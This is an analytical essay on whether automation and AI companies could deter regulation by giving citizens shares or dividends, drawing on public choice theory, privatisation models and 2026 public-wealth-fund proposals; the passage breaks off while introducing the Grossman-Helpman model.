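# Giving citizens a financial stake in automation companies as a defence against regulation

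## Why small groups often win against large ones in regulation

A company that earns its money by automating work may face voters who want to tax it, slow it down or ban part of what it does. It can defend itself in two broad ways. In direct lobbying, it pays people to persuade legislators and officials. In the stakeholding strategy, it gives many citizens a stake in the company to give them a reason to oppose such rules. A stake is a claim on the company's income or value, such as shares, a dividend, a payment or a credit on a bill, so people who hold one lose money when a rule hurts the company.

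A company can lobby and also give citizens a financial stake. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists campaign donations, lobbying, political connections and charitable gifts among the tools of a large American corporation, along with the blocs of voters it can sway among its employees or even its customers. But money spent on lobbyists can't also go to citizens, so a company has to decide which use of its money is more effective.

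The best-known theories on this question come from public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests. Their central prediction is that small groups whose members each have a lot to gain or lose tend to beat large groups whose members each have only a little. This looks discouraging for the stakeholding strategy, because a company that gives stakes to millions of people is building a large group whose members each have little to gain or lose.

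### Why large groups stay unorganised

In a hypothetical case, five firms make the same product, and a new rule would raise their combined profits by $100 million a year. The rule would cost 50 million customers $3 a year each, or $150 million in total, so the country as a whole would lose. Each firm would gain $20 million. If one firm believes that a $2 million campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, the campaign is worth $4 million to it, even if the other four contribute nothing. A customer who fights the rule can save at most $3. One letter or one afternoon of campaigning will almost certainly not change the result, and a customer who does nothing saves the same $3 if other people defeat the rule.

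People with a small shared interest tend to leave the work of defending it to others. This is the collective-action problem, and the American economist Mancur Olson gave it its classic form. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that self-interested people in a large group will not act on a common interest, even when they all want the same thing and agree on how to get it, unless they are coerced or those who take part get a separate reward. Political scientists had mostly assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. In *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary, Olson (2008) illustrated the point with arithmetic. Someone who acts alone for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, but in a group of a million they get only a millionth.

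Olson used the advantage of small groups to explain why American business has so many lobbies even though businesspeople are a small minority of voters. Most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Olson used the term "group of one" for a very large firm with a political interest that no other firm shares. Such a firm has no collective-action problem, because it pays the whole cost of lobbying and keeps the whole gain.

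Those figures are more than sixty years old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Under Olson's theory, lobbying should rise after a merger, because the industry has fewer firms and the merged firm gets a larger share of whatever the industry wins. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) found large and persistent increases in lobbying after mergers, both by individual firms and by trade associations, and weaker evidence of a similar rise in campaign contributions.

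Some large groups do organise, which Olson explained by selective incentives, benefits that go only to those who join or contribute. The American Medical Association offered doctors journals they needed for their work and help in defending malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of those services. A dividend that goes to every citizen is the opposite of a selective incentive, because holders receive the same amount whether or not they campaign.

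Shares have the same weakness. Olson observed that the small stockholders of a big corporation have the legal power to dismiss bad managers but almost never use it, because anyone who organised a revolt would do the work while the other stockholders got most of the gain. If small owners will not organise to protect their company from its own managers, there is little reason to expect them to organise against a legislature.

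### What industries get from politicians

Olson explained who organises, and George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked what organised industries then obtain. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, whereas the older view held that governments regulate to protect the public. Economists now use the term "regulatory capture" for regulation that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

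In this account, an industry wants rent, which means income above what a firm needs to stay in business. According to Stigler, the state can supply it in four ways, by paying a subsidy, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. His leading example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. An industry that wants to keep a rent has to limit the number of people who receive it. The stakeholding strategy deliberately adds recipients in the hope of gaining political protection.

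Politicians grant these favours because parties need votes and resources, and an industry can provide both. Voters seldom punish them, because learning about each measure takes effort and most measures cost any one voter very little. Stigler pointed out that no representative can hold office on the combined support of everyone who dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. Those people have too little in common, while each industry that loses its favour will work hard to elect somebody else. He wrote that the political system tends "to disregard the lesser preferences of majorities and minorities", and a citizen's preference for protecting a $10 dividend is likely to be one of these.

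Stigler's evidence was mixed. His theory fit the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold off a new competitor. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, which put it in competition with the trains. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. Over half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner considered the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. A later critic in ProMarket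 listed overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article and gave its line about acquired regulation as the main example.

Stigler was mostly thinking of industries that wanted rules, whereas a company that fears a tax on automation wants fewer of them. Later writers have extended his idea to cover such companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, and counts weak regulation, or none, as a possible case. By this definition, persuading a legislature to drop a bad rule is not capture, whether the company or its stakeholders do the persuading. In the paper's 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, held in early 2024, most of the experts worried more about rules that were too weak than about rules that shut out competitors, though most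 also thought that capture had not yet happened in the United States. The older worry about industries that want rules also persists in the current debate. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulating AI but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers.

### Why no industry gets everything it wants

If organised industries always won, there would be little for an automation company to fear, and no reason to give anything away. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, turned Stigler's argument into a model in which they win only in part. In Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), a politician moves money from one group to another and tries to come out with as much support as possible:

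M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here M is the politician's net support and N is the number of voters. Each of the n voters who gain supports the politician with probability f, and each of the remaining N − n voters, who pay, opposes the politician with probability h. f rises with the amount each winner receives and h with the amount each loser pays, although the politician can spend part of the money on reducing the losers' opposition.

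Suppose a politician controls the price an industry may charge. Each increase pleases producers and annoys customers. A sensible politician stops raising the price when the next increase would lose as much support as it gains, which normally happens before the price reaches the level that suits the industry best. Both sides get part of what they want, and the price changes if either becomes stronger or weaker. Peltzman still describes industry influence in these less absolute terms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports his view that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour big firms. For example, proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can afford it more easily than a small innovator.

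The model also bears on how widely to spread a stake. Peltzman credited Stigler with a law of diminishing returns to group size, under which adding more winners eventually backfires because each one gets less. When that happens depends on how people respond to small sums. Suppose a company has $100 million a year to give away. If it pays $1,000 each to 100,000 people and wins over 60% of them, it gains 60,000 supporters. If it instead pays $10 each to 10 million people and wins over 2%, it gains 200,000, so spreading the money widely works better. But if most people never notice the $10 and only 0.1% are won over, the company gains 10,000 supporters and has wasted most of its money. These numbers are made up, and theory alone cannot supply the real ones. Later economists have built formal models of how widely to distribute shares, but those also rest on assumptions about how voters respond.

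A stake could also work by making opponents indifferent. In Peltzman's formula, a politician gains when a voter stops opposing them, even if that voter never becomes a supporter. A company that only wants to be left alone may therefore get most of what it needs from people who used to favour a ban and no longer care much either way.

### Votes without campaigners

So far "support" has meant both voting for a candidate who opposes a rule and giving money, going to meetings or recruiting neighbours. Olson distinguished between the two, citing Samuel Johnson's remark that most of the English would have voted to bring back the exiled Stuart kings if a vote could do it, but would not have given twenty shillings to the cause.

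One ballot almost never decides a large election, so by strict calculation nobody should bother to vote. Olson's answer was that people ignore effort and expense below a certain threshold. For many of them, voting on a sunny day falls below it, while paying dues does not. A union member who would never pay dues voluntarily will gladly vote for a rule that makes everybody pay. The threshold seems a little ad hoc, but it matches what people do. It also predicts fairly clearly that a modest stake in automation companies may shift votes but will rarely turn citizens into campaigners.

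Stakes can do only so much by themselves. Most regulation never comes up for a popular vote, and at a general election a voter has one ballot to cover every issue. Legislators and officials settle most rules in committees and agencies, where a preference that nobody voices counts for little. For the stake to matter there, somebody has to tell the holders that a rule threatens their income and make it very easy for them to object. The company is the obvious candidate, because as a "group of one" it has reason enough to pay for the organising. Persuading or organising the public to put pressure on legislators and officials is called outside lobbying, and it costs money on top of the stakes. A company that hopes to save on lobbyists by giving the money to citizens may therefore have to pay for lobbying as well as the stakes.

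### Why automation sharpens the question

Workers at ordinary companies are already a group of voters with a serious stake in their employer. A person whose wage depends on a firm knows they have far more to lose than someone with a $10 dividend. *Firms as Electoral Monopsonies* (Avenancio-León, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which this turns into political power. Workers may take on their employer's interests unprompted, because they expect their jobs to depend on the election, or the employer may try to shape those expectations. In the paper's survey, people who worked for a major local employer were more likely to say that their employer influenced how they voted. The paper's model also implies that this influence can substitute for campaign spending.

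A highly automated company has plenty of money for lobbyists but hardly any voters whose living depends on it. It may earn as much as a manufacturer with 50,000 workers while employing 2,000 people, most of them in one or two cities. Meanwhile, the people whose jobs it has replaced have suffered the kind of large personal loss that gets people to organise. Giving citizens a financial stake is one way for the company to gain voters who depend on it, though a small payment is a weak substitute for a wage.

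The share of American national income that goes to workers fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that further automation would raise average wages even as labour's share kept falling, but could also widen inequality and cut pay in some sectors. If that is right, automation companies may face more anger from voters in particular trades and places than from the country as a whole.

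The value of lobbyists also depends on how hostile the country is. Olson thought an industry is strongest on questions that concern few people outside it, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, where it is often the only organised group involved. On questions that divide the whole nation, it faces unions and other large organised groups and loses most of its advantage. A technical exemption for one kind of software is the first kind of question, while a tax on automation or a ban on replacing certain workers is probably the second. In the mid-twentieth century, the National Association of Manufacturers, which a handful of very big firms funded and controlled, spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop the measures it opposed.

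## Proposals to give the public a share of AI companies

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain valuation, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, which holds investments and may pay dividends to citizens. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, mentions the tax as a possible way to fund OpenAI's newer plan.

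Companies would pay this rate every year. If they paid in newly issued shares and nobody sold any, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half of it after 28.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed a commitment that, unlike Altman's tax, a company could adopt by itself. An AI company would promise, long before it was rich, to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformation of the economy could produce them. The rate would rise in brackets, like an income tax, but the brackets would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

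The paper gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion, or about $488 billion. The expected cost of the promise in 2019 was far lower, at about $650 million, assuming a 1% chance that the company would earn such profits and then owe that sum every year forever. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor, gave away in 2015.

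O'Keefe and colleagues argue that sharing the gains through the clause would reduce "popular political pressure for drastic responses", because people whose standard of living survives automation may be less likely to support a destabilising response. They present this as a benefit to society, but a company that fears a ban or a heavy tax would benefit too. They add that signing would show a serious commitment to developing AI for the common good. Directors could probably defend the promise in an American court, because judges have long accepted that a company's gifts to charity can serve its interests.

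But the clause has obvious gaps as a defence against regulation. It pays nothing until profits are enormous, and voters may turn against a company well before then. The money might go to retraining programmes instead of directly to individuals. It could also go to people all over the world, which O'Keefe and colleagues count as an advantage over most taxes, but most of those people can't vote in the country that regulates the company.

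### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people with no investments. According to the passage Gardels quotes, the fund would make long-term investments in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out the initial funding together. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory".

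In June, President Trump said of AI companies that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year, that OpenAI would donate the shares, and that the returns might fund a dividend for American households. A few days later, Trump predicted that the top companies would agree, according to Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that some of them had not known about any such plan.

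Trump's officials also seemed to favour different plans. Fortune (2026) cited a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred putting the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the government opens for children. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump favoured "pre-distribution" over handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets early so that they earn income from them later.

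In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. At OpenAI's valuation of just over $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped that other AI developers would give similar stakes, and the shares could end up in Trump Accounts or similar accounts. The deal would probably need an act of Congress. Fortune (2026) reported in June that donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but that the government would still need legal authority to hold them.

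Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, would require companies to give up ten times as much. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days, so that the public would own half of only the AI business.

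A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and vote its shares. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and separate seats would represent labour and AI safety expertise. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes Sanders as saying the government would also have equal representation on each company's board.

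Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. That would leave nothing for health care, education and housing, which the dividend is also meant to support under the bill. A fund made up of shares can pay out 5% in cash only if the companies pay dividends that large or the fund sells stock. The office also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell, but citizens would receive less too, because the dividend is a percentage of the fund's value.

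Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and in June it had no other official cosponsors.

In June, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, published an *Economic Policy Framework* that ties each proposal to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). With unemployment at about 5%, Anthropic already supports permanent investment accounts. These would go first to young people entering work and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to every working-age adult. The government could put shares in AI companies into the accounts, and holders could withdraw money to retrain or move for a job. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

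The framework also lists "digital dividends", funded by taxes on the digital sector, among possible revenue sources for a future in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. A similar list of ways to spread the money includes a wealth fund with stakes in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related suggestion in an essay the same month. Fortune (2026) reported that he would consider a universal basic income, paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the tax on capital gains.

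### How the plans differ

Trump has not given enough detail to compare his idea with the others. The rest differ as follows:

| Plan | Voluntary or compulsory | Who holds the shares | Voting rights | Companies covered | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2021 tax | Compulsory | Public fund, then partly citizens | Not specified | All above a certain valuation | Cash and shares |
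| Windfall Clause | Voluntary, then binding | Nobody, as the company donates profits | None | Any AI company that signs | Payments or services |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Public fund | Not specified | AI companies and firms that use AI | Possibly cash |
| Reported 5% stake | Voluntary | Government or citizens' accounts | Not specified | OpenAI, ideally others too | Possibly savings |
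| Sanders's bill | Compulsory | Public fund | Yes, plus board seats | All with $200 million in AI sales | Cash and services |
| Anthropic's accounts | Undecided for AI companies | Citizens' accounts | Not specified | The wider economy, possibly including AI companies | Savings |
| Digital dividend | Compulsory | Nobody, as it is a tax | None | The digital sector | Undecided |

If OpenAI alone gave the public a 5% stake and voters became friendlier to AI in general, every other developer would benefit without paying anything. This is Olson's collective-action problem again, but among a handful of companies instead of millions of citizens. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to want other developers to join in, whatever its other aims. O'Keefe and colleagues saw a similar danger and wanted the Windfall Clause to leave signatories able to compete with companies that refused to sign.

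Spreading the stake across the industry ties its owner less closely to any one company. Someone with shares only in OpenAI loses money when a rule hurts OpenAI, and may gain from a rule that hurts its rivals. Someone with a small piece of a fund that owns half the economy has much less reason to care about either rule, but might still oppose a general tax on automation, since it would affect most of what the fund owns.

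Cash payments and savings accounts also give voters different things to lose. A yearly payment is easy to notice, and a rule that threatens it puts next year's income at risk. An account may eventually be worth more, especially to a young person, but voters may not think much about money they can't spend yet.

Voting rights change the purpose of the stake. Sanders wants the public to own shares partly because Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". His commission could use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. A company trying to protect itself from regulation would want citizens to have the income without the votes. People disagree about whether a government with shares would regulate more strictly.

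### The poll on a 50% transfer

Sanders's idea is popular, at least when a pollster describes it in one sentence. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 69% of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans. Verasight, a survey company, questioned 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June and named no outside sponsor for the poll.

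Verasight randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the question. The 69% comes from the version that left Sanders out. The other began by saying that he had recently proposed the legislation. Support in that version was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. If about half the sample saw each version, the five-point difference in overall support could easily be chance. The share who *strongly* supported the plan was three points higher when the question named Sanders, as Gizmodo pointed out.

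The survey question, as Gizmodo printed it, doesn't mention any arguments against the plan or any effect on investment or existing shareholders, many of whom hold stock through their pensions. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists property rights, reduced investment and the effect of the survey's wording among the objections. Support would probably fall in a real campaign, when opponents could pay to make those points. Schena (2026) adds that such a fund would require many hard choices, which a one-sentence question can't cover.

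The same people also wanted strict regulation. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent reviews of the most powerful AI models and 81% thought the government should be able to block a dangerous one. Only 9% believed that AI companies' own proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public. Many Americans must therefore want both a share of the companies and tight rules for them. The poll can't show whether they would still want the rules after a few years of receiving dividends, but it suggests that many people would be suspicious of a company offering shares.

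### Stated purposes and suspected motives

The companies describe these plans as a matter of fairness. OpenAI says that everyone should be able to share in the gains from AI, whatever their wealth. Anthropic says that AI companies with transformative returns have an obligation to see that people share them broadly. It also says it would support rules to slow job losses if unemployment rose to around 10%, provided the rules applied to every firm. This suggests that Anthropic is not only trying to avoid regulation, although uniform rules would also stop its competitors from overtaking it.

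Some investors suspect more self-interested motives. They told Axios that OpenAI's 5% offer looked like a "PR stunt" to make people think they would benefit from a technology that threatens their jobs. One, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, called it a "political move" to gain favour with the Trump administration. This is somewhat plausible because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. But the investors were guessing, and seeking the administration's favour is closer to lobbying than to the stakeholding strategy, since an offer designed to please a few officials could succeed even if no citizen heard of it.

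Axios' *Trump* (2026) comes closer to the stakeholding strategy. It reported that some industry leaders thought AI's poor public image would improve if all Americans shared in the wealth, and that supporters in the industry had floated stakes of 1% to 5%. But improving AI's image is a more modest goal than getting citizens to fight a regulation. Some critics think the idea is too complicated. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, wrote that governments should "JUST. TAX. THEM."

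### Anthropic's shares go on sale

Since the summer, the public's clearest opportunity to own part of an AI developer has been to buy shares in one. Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares had begun trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering at $83 a share that raised about $93.5 billion. In October, Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026) had reported that the company might set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors. The final figure was reportedly about 15%, according to a brief Chinese news item, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO中约15%的股份据悉售予散户投资者* (2026), which would be around $14 billion of stock. Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that individuals in Europe could also buy shares.

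These buyers now have a stake in Anthropic, but they paid full price for it. The sale probably did little for people without savings, who may have the most to fear from automation. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all equities, a gap that a fund or universal accounts are meant to close.

The buyers also got very little control. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9%. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four.

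## The case that citizens with a stake will defend the company

Two economic models suggest that a seller who wants political protection should underprice the shares, limit how many each person can buy, and reward buyers for not reselling. Anthropic did almost the opposite when it sold its shares at full price. Both models concern privatisation, in which a government sells a state-owned company, but their logic also applies to a private company that fears regulation.

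### Selling shares cheaply to win an election

In *Machiavellian Privatization*, Biais and Perotti (2002) imagine a right-wing government facing a left-wing opposition in an election. Owners of capital already support the government. The median voter, who sits in the middle of the range of opinion and so decides a majority vote, would gain from the redistribution the opposition favours, so the government expects to lose.

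Before the election, the government sells a state-owned company. Citizens decide whether to buy shares, then they vote, and the winner sets policy. If the opposition wins, its redistributive policies reduce the value of the shares. Neither party can bind itself in advance, so the opposition can't win over shareholders by promising to leave their shares alone. A median voter who owns enough shares would lose more from redistribution than they would gain, so they vote for the government.

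Suppose a middle-class household would gain $500 from the opposition's policies, and a share is worth $100 if the government wins but $80 if the opposition does. The household loses $20 per share if the opposition wins, so it will prefer the government only if it owns more than 25 shares. At $100 each, these would cost over $2,500, which is probably more than such a household wants to put into one company. Its own vote will almost certainly not decide the election, so it has no political reason to buy the shares and will do so only if they are a bargain.

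The government would like to sell its bargain only to the middle class, but the law generally forbids a seller in a large offering to favour one group of investors. Biais and Perotti explain in *Machiavellian Underpricing*, an early version of the article, that the government's main tool is therefore the price. Underpricing means selling shares for less than the market will pay, so that buyers gain at once. If the government charges $85, people will want more shares than are on offer, and it will have to ration them. It can then choose a rationing scheme that suits the voters it wants to win over. For example, a limit of 30 shares per buyer would still give the household enough to change its vote, but would be too low to interest a millionaire.

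Inequality makes this more expensive. Where incomes are very unequal, the median voter is poorer and has more to gain from redistribution, so it takes more shares to change their vote. Poorer people are also less willing to buy shares, according to *Machiavellian underpricing* (1998), another version of the working paper. If the household in the example stood to gain $1,000 from the opposition, it would need more than 50 shares, and the government might have to charge $60 to get it to buy that many. The discount per household would rise from about $400 to about $2,000. In very unequal countries the government may have to give the shares away, which it usually does through vouchers that citizens exchange for them.

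Free shares also prevent a self-fulfilling defeat. Suppose each household expects the others not to buy, and so expects the opposition to win and the shares to fall to $80. No household will then pay $85 for them, and the opposition wins. People who receive free shares hold them whatever they expect their neighbours to do. In this example a price below $80 would also work, since the shares would be worth more than their price whichever side won.

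The government needs to sell only enough shares cheaply to win over the median voter, and can auction the rest to richer investors after the election. But sometimes even the whole company is not enough. If the government first has to pay off insiders, such as managers and employees who could block the sale, too little may be left for voters. And if inequality is extreme, the median voter would gain more from redistribution than from any feasible number of shares.

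An automation company could take the government's place as the seller, with a party that wants to tax or ban automation as the opposition. But a government that underprices a state company gives away public property to win votes, while an automation company's existing owners would pay for the discount themselves. They will therefore prefer small stakes, which give people little to lose. If a new rule cut OpenAI's share price by a fifth, the 5% stake under discussion in July would lose only about $25 per American. Under Sanders's plan for a $7 trillion fund, the same fall would cost each person about $4,100, which could plausibly change a vote.

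### Keeping the shares spread out

A seller who offers cheap shares to win political support gains none if small investors sell them on the first day of trading. Baake and Oechssler (1998), in *Does Rationing of Shares Increase Revenues in Initial Public Offerings?*, show how a seller might prevent this. They consider a former state monopoly, such as a telephone network, that will need regulation for years after its sale and whose profits depend heavily on how tough the regulator is. In September 1997, for instance, Deutsche Telekom's share price fell sharply after the German minister for telecommunications announced that competitors would pay less than expected for access to its network.

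Baake and Oechssler assume that regulation becomes softer as more voters own shares. Shareholders don't have to be a majority, because politicians will hesitate to annoy a bloc of several million people. In a later version of the model, they derived this effect from competition between parties. Spreading the shares more widely increased support for regulation that favoured the firm, which improved the government's chances of re-election.

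The model has three dates: the seller issues the shares, trading begins, and the company's profits become known. Richer people want more shares, so an auction would leave them with most of the company. The seller can instead announce a cap and give each buyer the shares they ask for, up to that cap. It can also promise a loyalty bonus of extra shares to buyers who keep theirs until the last date.

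The seller needs both measures, because the cap spreads the shares and the bonus keeps them spread. With only a cap, small investors sell at once to richer people who wanted more, and the shares end up with whoever would have bought them at auction. If there is only a bonus, the same people own the company as before, through more shares that are each worth proportionally less.

The combination can even raise more money than an auction. Suppose an auction would sell 100 million shares to wealthy investors at $20 each, because they expect tough regulation. If two million voters will hold the shares instead, buyers expect softer regulation and value each share at $25. The seller can charge $22, which looks like a generous discount, and still raise $200 million more than the auction would have. The company thus recovers part of the cost of buying goodwill through the higher share price. This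 only works if the company's value depends strongly enough on the number of shareholders. Baake and Oechssler find that rationing never pays for an ordinary competitive firm whose value doesn't depend on regulation. A company that could face a ban on its main product is probably closer to the telephone monopoly than to such a firm.

The main example is Deutsche Telekom, which the German government began to sell in 1996. More than two million private investors bought shares, many for the first time. They could have made over 21% by selling right away. Those who kept their shares for two years would receive one extra share for every ten they held, up to 30 extra shares. Six months after the sale, between 70% and 80% of investors still had their shares.

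That is encouraging, but six months was only a quarter of the way to the bonus, so these investors still had a reason to wait. A company that wants protection for decades would have to keep offering new bonuses. *Privatization under Regulatory Lobbying* (Valderrama, 2011) cites a study of 209 privatised firms in which individuals' holdings stayed roughly constant for three years after the sale. This isn't conclusive, because the total can stay the same while fewer individuals hold it, and the number of people is what matters at an election. A public wealth fund avoids the problem if citizens can't sell their right to its dividends.

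Governments tend to underprice the shares they sell. Valderrama cites an average first-day gain of 34% across 630 share sales in 59 countries between 1977 and 1997. Baake and Oechssler give an average of about 15% or more for initial public offerings generally. The difference is consistent with a political motive, but a government might also underprice shares to show investors that it won't interfere with the company later.

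It is less clear whether wider ownership softens regulation. British Telecom offered small investors a loyalty bonus much like the German one, and the government capped its average price increases at three percentage points below inflation when it sold the company in 1984. Five years later the regulator tightened the cap to 4.5 points below inflation. The shareholders didn't prevent this, though the regulator might have tightened the cap further if there had been fewer of them. British politicians still seem to have believed in the strategy. Baake and Oechssler quote an account that says the Conservative government sold most of its remaining telecoms shares before the 1992 election partly to make it harder for Labour to undo the privatisation.

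Valderrama's model implies nearly the opposite of Baake and Oechssler's. If a government sells shares to many small investors, each owns too little to bargain with it. If it sells to a few large institutions, each has enough at stake to join the others in paying the government for favourable regulation. This is again Olson's argument about small groups. Both models can be right, since Baake and Oechssler's shareholders influence regulators through elections and Valderrama's through private negotiation.

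### When a citizen opposes a rule

Citizens in these models compare what a policy does to their shares with what it does for them otherwise. For a single regulation, the comparison is simple. A citizen opposes the rule if their share of the company's loss is greater than the harm the rule spares them:

s·L > h

Here s is the fraction of the company that the citizen owns, L is the rule's cost to the company, and h is the value to the citizen of the harm the rule prevents, such as a lost job or a higher price. The condition can fail even for a shareholder. Baake and Oechssler mention that a shareholder who makes many phone calls may gain more from cheap calls than they lose in dividends.

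Suppose a country has 250 million adults, and a rule would cost an automation company $20 billion while preventing $40 billion of harm. If the harm falls equally on everyone, the rule saves each adult $160. With a 5% public stake, citizens bear $1 billion of the company's loss, or $4 each, so every adult gains $156 overall and favours the rule. Even if the public owned the entire company, adults would still favour the rule, because each would lose $80 and gain $160.

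But suppose 100 million adults bear all the harm, perhaps because the company is automating their occupations. The rule saves each of them $400, and they strongly support it. The other 150 million gain nothing from it and lose $4 each. If everyone votes on these gains and losses alone, 60% of adults oppose the rule, and it fails even though it would have left the country $20 billion better off. Without the stake, those 150 million people would have had no reason to vote either way, and the rule would have passed with the support of the 100 million.

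This is the best case for the stakeholding strategy. The company only has to give people who were indifferent a small financial reason to oppose regulation. It doesn't have to win over anyone it has harmed.

The majority is fragile, though. If the rule saved each of the 150 million even $5, perhaps through slightly lower electricity bills, they would all switch to supporting it. They would also switch if they thought they had more than a 1% chance of being among the harmed, since 1% of $400 is $4. Plenty of people who still have their jobs would think their risk is higher than that. The majority would be much more secure under full public ownership, because each of the 150 million would then lose $80 and would oppose the rule unless they thought their chance of being harmed was above 20%.

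More generally, suppose the public owns a fraction θ of the company in equal parts, and the rule costs the company L and prevents total harm H. A citizen opposes the rule only if their own harm is less than θL/H times the average. In the example, this threshold is 2.5% of the $160 average, so only people who suffer less than $4 of harm oppose the rule. If everyone suffers equally, a 5% public stake makes citizens oppose only rules that cost the company more than 20 times as much as the harm they prevent, which few serious proposals do.

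Economists have applied the same reasoning to tariffs. *Griliches Lecture 3* (Helpman, 2009) restates a 1984 model by Wolfgang Mayer in which citizens vote on the tariff that protects an industry from imports. A tariff raises the industry's profits but also the prices everyone pays, so voters want one only if they own more than an average share of the industry. If a few rich families own the industry, the median voter owns almost none of it and should want to subsidise its foreign competitors. Helpman notes that governments don't do this. Voters' shareholdings therefore can't be the only influence on how a government treats an industry, and the obvious missing factor is political spending by organised interests.

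### If everyone is an owner

"Protection for Sale", a 1994 article by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, models how organised money influences trade policy, and also contains the main theoretical objection to the stakeholding strategy. Their book *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000) describes the model as a market in which a policymaker sells trade policies and interest groups buy them. Each group consists of people with capital or skills tied to one industry, and tells the policymaker how much it would contribute for each policy that might be adopted. The policymaker then chooses the policies that maximise a weighted sum of contributions and national welfare.

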